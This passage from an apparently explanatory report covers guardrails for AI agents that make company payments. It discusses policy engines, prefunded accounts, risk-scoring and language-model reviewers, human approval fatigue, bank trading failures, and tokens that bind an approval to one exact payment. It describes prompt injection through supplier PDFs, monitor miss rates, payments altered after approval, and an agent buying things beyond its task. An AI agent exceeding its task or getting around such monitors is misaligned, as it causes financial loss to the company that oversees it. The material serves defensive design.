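Anderson's model assumes that the system has correctly identified its users. A policy engine can meet all three conditions and still approve a payment for a thief who has the agent's credentials, provided the payment is within the limits.

### Which policies a mechanism can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only certain kinds of policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Policy engines and the code of smart-contract wallets work this way.

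Let σ be a complete sequence of payments and Γ the set of sequences that the policy allows. Let σ[..i] be the first i payments and τ any continuation. Schneider showed that a policy is enforceable in this way only if, for every σ:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

If a sequence of payments breaks the policy, it must do so by some point in the sequence, and no later payment can repair the breach. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property.

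A budget on total payments passes the test. If the budget is $5,000 and the agent proposes payments of $2,000, $2,000 and $1,500, the third would bring the total to $5,500, and no later payment could reduce it. The engine can therefore enforce the budget by refusing the third payment, and it needs to store only the running total.

A budget that subtracts refunds is harder to enforce. Suppose the company wants net spending to be at most $5,000 at the end of the month. An overspend on the 20th would be acceptable if a refund arrived on the 30th, but the engine cannot predict on the 20th whether one will. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, that net spending never exceeds $5,000, which blocks some payments that would have turned out to be acceptable.

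The rule "The agent eventually pays every genuine invoice" fails the test because the agent could still pay an overdue invoice tomorrow, however late it is, so the breach never becomes final. In Schneider's similar example from online commerce, a mechanism can stop a seller from doing anything else before delivering a service that a customer has paid for, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop acting.

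Adding a deadline makes the breach final but does not make the policy enforceable. If the company must pay an invoice within 30 days, the passage of time causes the breach, and the engine cannot stop that. Schneider's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the mechanism must also be able to stop whatever would cause the breach. Blocking payments cannot ensure that suppliers are paid on time, so the company needs another process to find overdue invoices.

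The result also applies to prompt injection. A company might want a policy that the text in a supplier's PDF must not influence which account the agent pays. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have done with a different PDF, but the engine has access only to what the agent did. According to Schneider, these mechanisms cannot enforce such information-flow policies exactly. The engine can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a list of approved accounts, but this also blocks payments to genuine new suppliers. A stricter rule always preserves safety, but the strictest possible rule allows no payments.

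Schneider also warns that a rule has to cover every way of performing the action it is meant to control. An agent can send money from a digital-currency wallet by making a transfer, granting an allowance or signing a message for someone else to submit. MetaMask's outflow total does not currently include signatures such as those for Permit2, which lets a holder grant allowances by signing messages. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's analysis in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. An engine can prevent a payment that needs its signature, but it can at most detect that someone has drawn on an allowance outside it.

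### Where to keep the running total

A policy service can keep one total for several agents, wallets and payment methods if they all send their requests to it. It can also reserve money before a payment is signed. But the service applies its budget as a monitor, so it doesn't count payments signed through another route, and its total is then too low.

Card issuers count charges on the cards they issue, which is convenient when an agent buys from many merchants. However, the issuer does not see the company's bank transfers or blockchain payments, and its total can be out of date. Stripe warns of delays of up to 30 seconds, and an agent can make many purchases in that time.

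A counter in a smart contract avoids the problem of simultaneous payments, because the blockchain executes transactions that affect the same counter one after another. If $2,500 remains and two $2,000 payments arrive together, one executes and updates the total, and the other fails. When the account's own code enforces the counter, the limit is built in. But the counter covers only the accounts that use it, so if the company gives its agent separate wallets on three blockchains, each with a $5,000 budget, the agent can spend $15,000.

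The simplest counter is the balance of a prefunded account. The company gives the agent a separate account and deposits only what the agent needs for a short period. Every payment reduces the balance, and a payment that exceeds it cannot settle unless the account allows overdrafts. Fireblocks calls the vault balance a hard ceiling and recommends keeping it small, because it limits spending even if the customer's policy rules contain a mistake.

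Suppose the invoice company expects to pay $40,000 of invoices a week. It could move $40,000 into the agent's account each Monday and keep the other $460,000 where the agent has no access. An attacker who took over the agent on Monday could steal at most $40,000 before the next top-up, compared with $500,000 if the agent used the main account. If nobody noticed and the company refilled the account on each of the next three Mondays, the loss could reach $160,000. The maximum loss over any period is:

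maximum loss = opening balance + top-ups

An automatic top-up can remove most of the protection that a small separate account provides. If software refills the account whenever its balance falls below $10,000, the agent can eventually drain the main account through it. Fireblocks suggests topping up on a schedule and capping spending per period. It also recommends a separate vault for each agent, so that an attacker who compromises one agent cannot spend another's money.

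Prefunding limits in-policy loss but does not prevent it, because the agent can still pay a forged invoice from the balance. If the company underestimates the week's invoices, genuine payments fail until someone adds money, and if it overestimates them, it exposes more money than the agent needs.

### Signed authorisations that nobody has used yet

A running total can also be wrong because of when the engine counts a payment. AWS's service reports success once it has generated the signed x402 proof, so at that stage the money may not have moved. Until the authorisation expires, however, the company has to assume that it will. The company's true exposure is:

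exposure = settled payments + unexpired signed authorisations + unused allowances

Suppose the invoice company sets a weekly budget of $10,000. The agent's settled payments total $4,000, and it has signed five more authorisations of $1,000 each that nobody has submitted yet. An engine that counts only settled payments shows $6,000 available, but the company can safely commit only another $1,000. If the agent signs authorisations for that $6,000, the company could end up paying $15,000.

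MetaMask's limit could have a short gap of this kind. MetaMask estimates a transaction's value before signing but adds the value to the 24-hour total only after the transaction is confirmed. Two transactions sent in quick succession could each be checked against the same total and pass, unless MetaMask holds back the second until the first is confirmed.

An engine that reserves the sum before signing avoids this error, as long as it does not release the reservation too soon. AWS restores the money when signing fails, which is safe because no valid authorisation exists. If a merchant receives a signed authorisation and then stops responding, the engine should keep the reservation until the authorisation expires or the company cancels it. Otherwise the agent could spend the same budget elsewhere and the merchant could still collect the original payment.

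Short expiry times reduce the total value of outstanding authorisations. AWS's sample payment request has a maximum timeout of 300 seconds (five minutes). If an agent signs $1 of authorisations a minute and each lasts five minutes, about $5 is outstanding at any time. If each lasts a day, up to $1,440 is outstanding.

Variable-price payments raise the same problem. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced support for an x402 option called "upto", intended for services that charge by use, such as AI models. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that the agent authorises a ceiling instead of a fixed price. Suppose an agent with a $10 budget makes five requests at once, each with a ceiling of $2, and each ends up costing $0.30. If the engine reserves the ceilings, it ties up the whole budget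 until the final prices arrive, although the agent spends only $1.50. If the engine reserves $0.30 for each request, the agent can make many more, but the sellers could together charge more than $10. For agents that deal with untrusted websites, Fireblocks recommends exact-price payments over "upto".

A prefunded balance limits the loss even when the agent has signed for more than the account holds. If the account contains $10,000 and the agent has signed authorisations for $15,000, the blockchain rejects any payment that the remaining balance cannot cover. The order of submission determines who gets paid, so an attacker who submits quickly may collect while a genuine supplier does not. With an EIP-3009 authorisation, a failed payment does not use up the single-use number, so the recipient can try again after a top-up if the authorisation has not expired. The company should check which authorisations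 are outstanding before adding money.

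## Monitors that judge: risk scores, reviewing models and people

A policy engine can compare a $1,900 invoice with the cap and the budget, but it cannot check whether the company being billed ordered the work. A judging monitor estimates whether a payment is legitimate. It can be a statistical model that gives each payment a risk score, a language model that reviews what the agent proposes, or a person. Because this is an estimate, the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate payments and let illegitimate ones through.

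### What a judging monitor examines

Payment-fraud models learn from past transactions, some of which turned out to be fraudulent. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and Dai, 2025) describes a model for Visa's network that combines consumers' past behaviour with network signals such as response codes. A similar model could detect when a supplier that normally bills once a month sends three invoices in a week, but it would not usually have access to the finance manager's instructions to the agent.

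A reviewing language model can take those instructions into account. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a checker that examines each action before the agent's software carries it out. The checker receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full details of the proposed action and notes on its effects. It returns "allow" or "block", and the system also blocks the action if the checker returns an error or takes too long.

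With this information, a judging monitor could catch payments that no rule describes in advance:

- The agent pays Miller Ltd for a delivery that came from Miller Logistics. Both are approved suppliers, so the payment passes the list, but the purchase records don't match.
- A supplier's bank details change on Monday, and on Tuesday the new account receives four payments of just under $2,000. Each payment is within the cap, but the sequence is suspicious.
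- The finance manager asks the agent to pay this week's invoices, and it also buys a $600 software subscription. The purchase is affordable but isn't part of the task.

The company could write a rule for each of these once it had thought of them, but the next case would be different. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared fixed rules with four language models acting as judges, on a set of agent actions whose danger lay mainly in their meaning. The rules classified 48.1% of the actions correctly, while the models scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

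### From a score to a decision

To turn risk scores into decisions, the company sets thresholds. For example, it could approve payments that score below 0.3, send those between 0.3 and 0.8 to a person, and decline the rest. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), a framework for purchases made by agents, sorts payments into approve, review and decline in this way. Lowering a threshold catches more bad payments but causes more false alarms.

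A company can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms it will tolerate. The fraud model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) allows false alarms on 0.15% of legitimate transactions. It recalculates its threshold from the distribution of recent scores to stay near that rate as customers' behaviour changes. This keeps the reviewers' workload predictable, but a burst of fraud could raise recent scores, and with them the threshold, just when more payments need review.

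Such bursts happen in real payment systems. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a language-model agent on nine weeks of transactions from one such system, and the number of frauds per week ranged from 38 to 235.

### Why most alarms can be false

In the invoice example, 0.5% of payments are bad. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the bad payments and 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 payments, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 199 of the 9,950 good ones, so 45 of the 244 alarms, or about 18%, are real.

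In general, if p is the share of payments that are bad, r the share of bad payments that the monitor flags and f the share of good payments that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Good payments outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, so most alarms are false even when the monitor wrongly flags only a small share of good payments and catches most bad ones. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

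| Case | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of payments bad, 90% of those flagged, 2% of good payments flagged | 18% |
| Only 0.1% of payments bad | 4% |
| 2% of payments bad | 48% |
| Only 50% of bad payments flagged | 11% |
| All bad payments flagged | 20% |
| 5% of good payments flagged | 8% |
| Only 0.2% of good payments flagged | 69% |

Catching every bad payment instead of 90% of them barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current number raises it to 69%. A company that wants people to take alarms seriously should therefore reduce the false-alarm rate first.

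The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many bad payments other limits have already stopped. If a list of approved accounts blocks four-fifths of the company's bad payments before they reach the monitor, about 0.1% of the remaining payments are bad, and only 4% of alarms, or one in 23, are real. The company is safer than before, but a larger share of the alarms its reviewers check are false.

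At 200 payments a month, the company would get about five alarms a month, four of them false, and would miss roughly one bad payment a year. A finance manager could investigate five alarms properly. A company with 200,000 payments a month and the same rates would get nearly 4,900 alarms a month.

### How well payment-fraud models perform

Published results are hard to compare because researchers choose different thresholds and test on data with different amounts of fraud. On a public dataset of online transactions, the fixed version of the model in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* caught 90% of fraud, and 17% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. These figures are similar to those in the invoice example, but the study's other results imply that about 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, seven times the rate at the company in that example, so the model must have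 flagged about 16% of legitimate transactions.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* reports the opposite trade-off. Its model caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds (28%) and flagged only 190 of 114,044 legitimate transactions. About 86% of its alarms were real but, as before, about 3.4% of the transactions were fraudulent. The table recalculates both results for a company where 0.5% of payments are bad, assuming the models' error rates stay the same.

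| Monitor | Bad payments caught | Good payments flagged | Real alarms in the study | Real alarms if 0.5% of payments are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice example | 90% | 2% | n/a | 18% |
| *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* | 90% | 16% | 17% | 3% |
| *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* | 28% | 0.17% | 86% | 46% |

With the first of the two published models, the invoice company would investigate about 32 good payments a month. With the second, it would have about four false alarms a year but miss nearly nine of its 12 bad payments. Neither model matches the combination of 90% and 2% in the invoice example, so the example is optimistic compared with these two studies.

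Some test sets contain extra fraud by design. *SR-Fraud* kept every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate transactions, so 5.04% of its 16,140 transactions are fraudulent. This gives researchers enough frauds to study, but a larger share of alarms will turn out to be real fraud in the test than in ordinary traffic. The study also measures the share of the total value of fraud that is caught, which matters to a company that would rather catch one forged invoice for $40,000 than ten for $200.

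Yeh and colleagues report that their model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. This is Visa's own claim, and a relative improvement does not show how many alarms would be real.

### Language models that review an agent's actions

The most detailed public account of a reviewing model concerns computer commands, not payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that replaces a person's approval of each command. It works in five steps:

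1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing them within the project.
2. Every other proposed action goes to the reviewing model, together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions.
3. The model first gives a single yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If that answer is to block, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
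5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person.

The first pass alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second cut this to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. However, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. If these rates held for the invoice company's payments, the second pass would raise the share of alarms that were real from about 5% to about 51%. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

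In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history. A model could make the same mistake with payments, for example by treating "Pay what is due this week" as approval for an invoice from a supplier the finance manager has never heard of.

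The reviewer does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps hidden instructions in those files and pages from reaching the reviewer. The restriction is a serious problem for invoices, however, because the account number usually comes from the supplier's PDF, and a reviewer without the PDF cannot tell whether the agent copied the number correctly or invented it. The company could instead give the reviewer the account number it has on file for the supplier, which the sender of the PDF cannot alter.

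Later tests of the same product gave very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic had not received.

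By contrast, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of an outside stress test, reports that the system let through 81% of excessive actions and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. The testers built 128 scenarios that varied how much a request covered and how risky the environment was, and examined 253 actions. Only 160 of these were of a type that the system sends to the reviewing model, so some excessive actions got through because the model never reviewed them. Even among those 160, 70.3% of the excessive actions got through.

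These results can all be accurate, because each test used a different mix of actions. A company cannot apply a miss rate measured on computer commands to invoices. It would have to test the reviewer on its own past payments, including some bad ones.

Fixed rules can also be combined with a judging model. On a separate set of 630 actions, *AgentTrust* compared rules alone with rules plus a model that intervened only when it was confident. Adding the model cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. At the invoice company's rate of bad payments, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 18% to 19%, but far fewer bad payments would get through.

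A reviewing model also takes time. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a faster guard with a separate language-model judge on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Reviews took an average of 4.80 seconds per normal task with the judge and 1.33 seconds with the faster guard, but the agent completed 57 of 64 normal tasks with the judge and 51 with the guard. No violations got through with either system, but according to the study, the runs don't show that either system was responsible for this. Speed matters for card payments because Stripe waits only two seconds for a customer's server to respond. A company with a slower reviewer would have to run it before the agent presents the card.

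Companies should also decide whether a reviewer may change a payment or only stop it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, a 2026 study of language-model reviewers, gave each of two models 96 correct and 96 rule-breaking proposals. A reviewer with broad authority to overrule sometimes replaced a correct proposal with a wrong one. With one model, a gate that restricted this authority prevented eight such errors but also blocked two valid corrections. With the other, it prevented five errors and blocked no valid corrections. In the invoice example, a reviewer that can only block or escalate may delay payment to a genuine supplier, but it cannot redirect the money to the wrong account.

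### People and approval fatigue

A person can phone the supplier, check with the colleague who placed the order and notice things that nobody recorded. But people who approve many routine requests stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. When Anthropic first described the reviewer, it said that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and it later reported 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

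Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model's rate did not change as sessions got longer.

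The comparison probably understates what a careful finance manager would catch, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also sells the product the study favours. But the decline over a session supports the idea that repetition weakens attention.

When a monitor escalates a bad payment instead of blocking it, a person still has to reject it. If the monitor flags 90% of bad payments and the person rejects 60% of those, the two together stop 54%. If the person performed like Anthropic's testers, the two together would stop about 12%.

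The form of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. But they suggest that a finance manager would pay more attention to one list of the week's 50 invoices, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, than to 50 separate prompts.

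### Three trading failures

Banks and brokers have relied on alerts and blocks for decades, and official reports on three of their failures describe how people responded.

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up huge unauthorised positions and hidden them behind false trades. The bank's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), puts the loss at €4.9 billion. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about his trades, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. One alert concerned a €7 billion transaction with a fictitious counterparty.

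Staff nearly always followed the procedures, but these required them to resolve discrepancies without explicitly requiring them to verify the trader's explanations or inform their superiors. Kerviel lied, forged emails on seven occasions, and cancelled or modified the trades that staff questioned, which made the discrepancies disappear. The invoice company would repeat this mistake if it asked the agent to explain a suspicious payment and closed the alarm when the answer sounded plausible. The investigator needs evidence from another source, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

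A block might not have stopped Kerviel. His manager checked the desk's net position against its €125 million risk limit, but Kerviel's false trades offset his real ones, so the position appeared to be within the limit. A hard limit gives no protection if the person or agent it restricts can alter the figures used to check it.

The American broker Knight Capital failed much faster. On 1 August 2012, one of its eight order-routing servers was still running old code that no longer counted how much of an order it had already filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million.

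From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, the unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but no software connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and its figures lagged in heavy trading. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. An automatic block tied to the account's limit could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the problem.

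Citigroup had both alerts and blocks. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's financial conduct regulator, describes what happened next:

| Stage | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which the trader could not override | Cancelled orders worth $248 billion |
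| Soft warnings, which the trader could override | Stopped nothing, because the trader dismissed them all |
| Final confirmation displaying a total of about $196 billion | Stopped nothing, because the trader clicked "OK" |
| Later checks in the trading system | Rejected orders worth $7 billion and suspended others worth $163 billion |
| Sales before the trader noticed and cancelled | $1.4 billion |

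The order system listed 711 warnings in one window, which showed only 18 lines at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's regulatory arm, states that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The basket also triggered a soft warning about its total value, but the system lacked market data, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the value.

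The hard blocks worked on every order they covered, but they capped each order separately, at $2 billion, and the London desk had no hard block on the basket's total. A per-payment cap without a budget has the same weakness. Citigroup's New York desk had used a block on the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have prevented the incident.

The people watching for problems did not help either. A team covering for another during staff leave did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The PRA found that a separate team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. In an earlier Citigroup incident in 2018, the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, so staff handled them in sequence. A company that expects many alerts should rank them by potential loss, with the largest first.

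The comparison with AI agents has limits. Knight and Citigroup could trade out of their unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost $48 million on $1.4 billion of sales, or about 3%. A company that pays a thief may lose the whole amount. Citigroup's trader was also the person who received the warnings, whereas a company can prevent its agent from overriding them. Regulators write long reports only about alerts that failed, so these cases do not show how often alerts work.

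### Before settlement and after it

A monitor can prevent a loss only if it checks the payment before settlement. If it examines completed payments, as Knight's monitoring screen did, it can only report the loss. The company then has to try to recover the money, which it may be able to do by disputing a card charge or having a bank recall a transfer in time. For a blockchain payment that nobody can reverse, the company would need the recipient to agree to return the money.

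A monitor that detects a fraudulent payment only after it is made can still help prevent later ones. Suppose an attacker has the invoice company's agent pay a forged $2,000 invoice every minute. If a monitor reports the first payment at once but nobody stops the agent for 35 minutes, the company loses about $70,000. With the prefunded account, the loss is limited to $40,000, because the money runs out after 20 payments. The monitor would prevent more of the loss if it could suspend the agent without waiting for a person.

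Confirmed fraud also helps models recognise related payments. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* tested an extra mode that finds groups of linked frauds. This mode raised the share of such frauds caught from 52.3% to 56.7%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The study found that how quickly someone confirms each fraud limits the method more than the model does.

A company can gain some of that time by delaying risky payments. If it holds every first payment to a new account for a day before signing, the finance manager has until the next morning to call the supplier. A delay after signing could come too late, because the recipient may already be able to collect the money.

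## Tying the monitor's decision to the payment that executes

A monitor's approval covers a payment as it stood when the monitor examined it. Suppose the finance manager calls a supplier and approves a $1,850 invoice in the morning, and the company signs the payment that afternoon. In the meantime, someone could change the account number, faulty software could send the payment twice, or a currency the company needs to buy could become more expensive. Any of these could cost the company money even though the manager's decision was sound.

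Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the problem in language-model agents, where it arises when an agent reads or validates something in one step and acts on it in the next, and an attacker or another process changes it in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser and attributes the gap to the lack of a single step that both checks and acts. The page keeps changing while the language model decides what to do. Checking again just before acting shortens the gap but does not close it.

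The company can tie the monitor's decision to the payment that executes by turning the decision into a built-in limit. The monitor approves one particular payment, and the settling system rejects any payment that differs from it. The monitor can use facts that a bank or blockchain lacks, such as the result of a phone call, and the settling system enforces the decision when the payment executes. For a simple transfer, the limit usually only needs to fix the payee and amount and restrict the approval to a single use. A currency swap also needs a condition on its result.

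### Payments altered or repeated after approval

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes an attack on people who approve an agent's payments in a browser. The person approves a payment to Alice, and a malicious web page replaces Alice with another recipient at the moment of submission. In the study's tests, the attack defeated an ordinary approval prompt. The proposed defence, execution binding, records the recipient and amount at approval and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, so it doesn't matter how or when the page made the change. The check runs in the browser, however, so a payment that reached the bank by another route would settle unchecked.

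With an EIP-3009 authorisation, the same comparison happens at settlement, provided the monitor holds the signing key and signs only payments it has approved. If the monitor instead reports its approval to software that asks a separate service to sign, whoever controls that software can get a different payment signed.

Fixing the details does not stop someone from using an approval twice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), examines this problem in AP2. The paper points out that agents routinely retry requests and run tasks in parallel, so a valid mandate can arrive more than once even without an attacker. Someone could also copy a mandate from a log and present it to a different merchant.

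They built a verifier that screens each mandate before it reaches the merchant and makes two checks beyond the signature and expiry time. It accepts each mandate's number only once, and it compares a hash of the context (such as the task, agent, merchant and permitted action) with the hash inside the signed mandate. They then ran simulated attacks with each of these two checks switched on or off.

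| Checks in use | Same payment repeated | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Gets through | Gets through |
| With single use | Stopped | Gets through |
| With context | Gets through | Stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped |

The results follow from the logic of the checks, so they confirm that the software works but are little evidence of how often such attacks occur. The speed measurement is more informative. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 simulated payments a second, so a company has little reason to omit either check. The paper by Lan and colleagues predates version 0.2 of AP2, which assigns the payee check to particular parties but still doesn't require them to reject overlapping purchases.

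Single-use approvals create a problem when a component crashes partway through a payment. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this problem for a broker that controls agents' changes to cloud infrastructure. The broker marks an approval as used before it acts. After a crash, it allows a retry only if it can prove that the action never started. Otherwise the agent must obtain a new approval. If the invoice company followed the same rule, a crash could delay a supplier's payment, but a retry could not pay the supplier twice.

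### A single-use token for one exact payment

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, apply these ideas to financial agents in general. In their design the agent has no authority to pay. It can only submit a structured proposal, and a payment goes through four stages:

1. The agent states the action, asset, amount, recipient and payment route in fixed fields.
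2. A separate control component, which uses fixed rules and no language model, checks the proposal against the agent's registered identity, the mandate, the current policy and any human approval the policy requires.
3. If the proposal passes, the component signs a token that contains a hash of the exact proposal, the policy version, an expiry time and a single-use number. If it fails, the component records a reason code.
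4. The software that sends the payment checks the token against the payment in front of it, and marks the number as used in the same step.

A person or a reviewing model can contribute to the decision at the second stage, but the token records only the outcome. The agent may attach a reason for the payment, but that reason carries no authority.

The paper compares this design with two simpler ones. In the direct design, the agent could send payments without an independent check. The prompt-policy baseline checked proposals in the software that runs the agent but issued no token. The paper tests each design against 36 synthetic attacks, nine in each of four areas of finance: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations.

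| Attack | Cases | Direct access: got through | Prompt-policy baseline: got through | Full design: got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-date policy or prompt injection | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Approval used again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |

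All three designs accepted all eight valid payments. The baseline caught every attack that was visible in the proposal when it ran its check. Twelve of its 20 failures came from changes or repeats after the check, so no improvement to the check would have caught them.

The tests used no live language model, and the authors wrote both the attacks and the designs. They say they expect rates of exactly zero or one when a mechanism is mandatory or absent. The zero therefore shows only that the token does what its definition requires, and the 20 is not an estimate of how often prompt-based controls fail. The tests did not cover stolen keys, simultaneous requests or an attacker who controls the component that issues tokens.

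Whether the token amounts to a built-in limit depends on who checks it. If the company's own software checks it before calling the bank, an attacker with the bank login can skip the check. Gong and colleagues also describe a smart contract that would verify the token as part of settlement. An account that could pay only through such a contract would have a built-in limit.

A company may also want to withdraw approvals it has already given, for example after discovering that an attacker controls a supplier's email. The broker described by He and Yu does this with a counter. Each approval contains the counter's value when it was given, and the broker rejects any approval with an old value, so raising the counter by one cancels all outstanding approvals. In their prototype, the broker refreshes its copy of the counter every five seconds. The method works only for approvals that still have to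 pass through the broker, so it cannot recall a signed stablecoin authorisation that a supplier already holds.

### When the result changes but the payment does not

A token for an exact payment gives no protection if the same instruction produces a different result when it executes. This problem, called state drift, has already caused thefts. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes one in which a website offered a user a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency. The user's wallet simulated the transaction and displayed a tiny incoming payment. The attackers then changed the state of the contract behind the offer. About 30 seconds later, the user signed the transaction, which emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000. Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* reported the theft on 10 January 2025.

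The preview was accurate when the wallet produced it. ScamSniffer, which makes a browser security extension, recommends that wallets refresh their simulations before important steps and warn users about old ones. Those measures would have helped here, but an attacker can also act after the user signs. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested the ten browser wallet extensions that then offered simulation, including Coinbase's and MetaMask's, and found all of them vulnerable to this. The extensions simulate each transaction alone, so they cannot predict the effect of another that executes just before it in the same block.

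He and Yu's broker deals with drift by reading the live state again just before it acts. It goes ahead only if:

distance(state at approval, state now) ≤ tolerance

In the earlier currency example, the company's agent expected 8,911 euro tokens for 10,000 dollar tokens. With a 1% tolerance, a broker of this kind would cancel the swap if the quote had fallen below about 8,822. But if someone else's large trade executed after the second reading, the swap would still go through and yield only 8,086. He and Yu acknowledge that readings of the live state can be out of date. For cloud systems, where the broker cannot undo a change automatically, a late check may be the best available option.

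Blockchains can undo a transaction, so the check can take place after the payment has run but before it becomes final. A minimum output on a swap works this way. Some systems extend this to whole transactions. According to Stacks' *post conditions*, a signed transaction on the Stacks blockchain includes limits on which assets may move, and the network aborts the transaction if a contract exceeds them. The application's developer usually writes these conditions. Phantom, a wallet for Solana and other blockchains, adds its own checks to users' transactions to protect against misleading simulations. It warns developers that these checks can stop a transaction that would otherwise succeed.

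Post-conditions also have to check the right things. Tezos' *Postconditions on Transactions* describes a proposal by Arthur Breitman, who gave an example that standard conditions could miss. A malicious website might trick someone into lowering the asking price of a digital collectible. That transaction moves no assets, and the owner loses money only when someone buys the collectible.

### How Proof-Gated Signing derives the conditions

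The remaining problem is who should write the post-conditions. If the agent writes them, an attacker who manipulates the agent can have it set the minimum output to zero. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, gives the job to a separate guard that holds the signing key and derives the conditions from the owner's policy. The guard processes each transaction as follows:

1. It runs the proposed transaction on a local copy of the blockchain and records the effects on the wallet, including balances, allowances and payments to approved payees.
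2. It applies fixed rules to those effects. For example, only approved payees may receive direct payments, each up to a cap, and no untrusted contract may keep an allowance.
3. It checks the loss from the transaction against the policy at every price within a set range. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for a price at which the transaction would break the policy. If one exists, the guard refuses to sign and reports that price.
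4. It sets the post-conditions. In Ghosh's tests, the wallet may pay out no more of each asset than in the simulation and must receive at least 99% of what it received there. Approved payees must receive the amounts credited to them.
5. The solver searches again, this time for any result within those bounds that would break the policy. If it finds one, the guard removes the 1% tolerance and tries once more before refusing.
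6. The guard signs the transaction together with the conditions. The wallet's contract records the balances, runs the transaction and compares the results. If any condition fails, it undoes everything.

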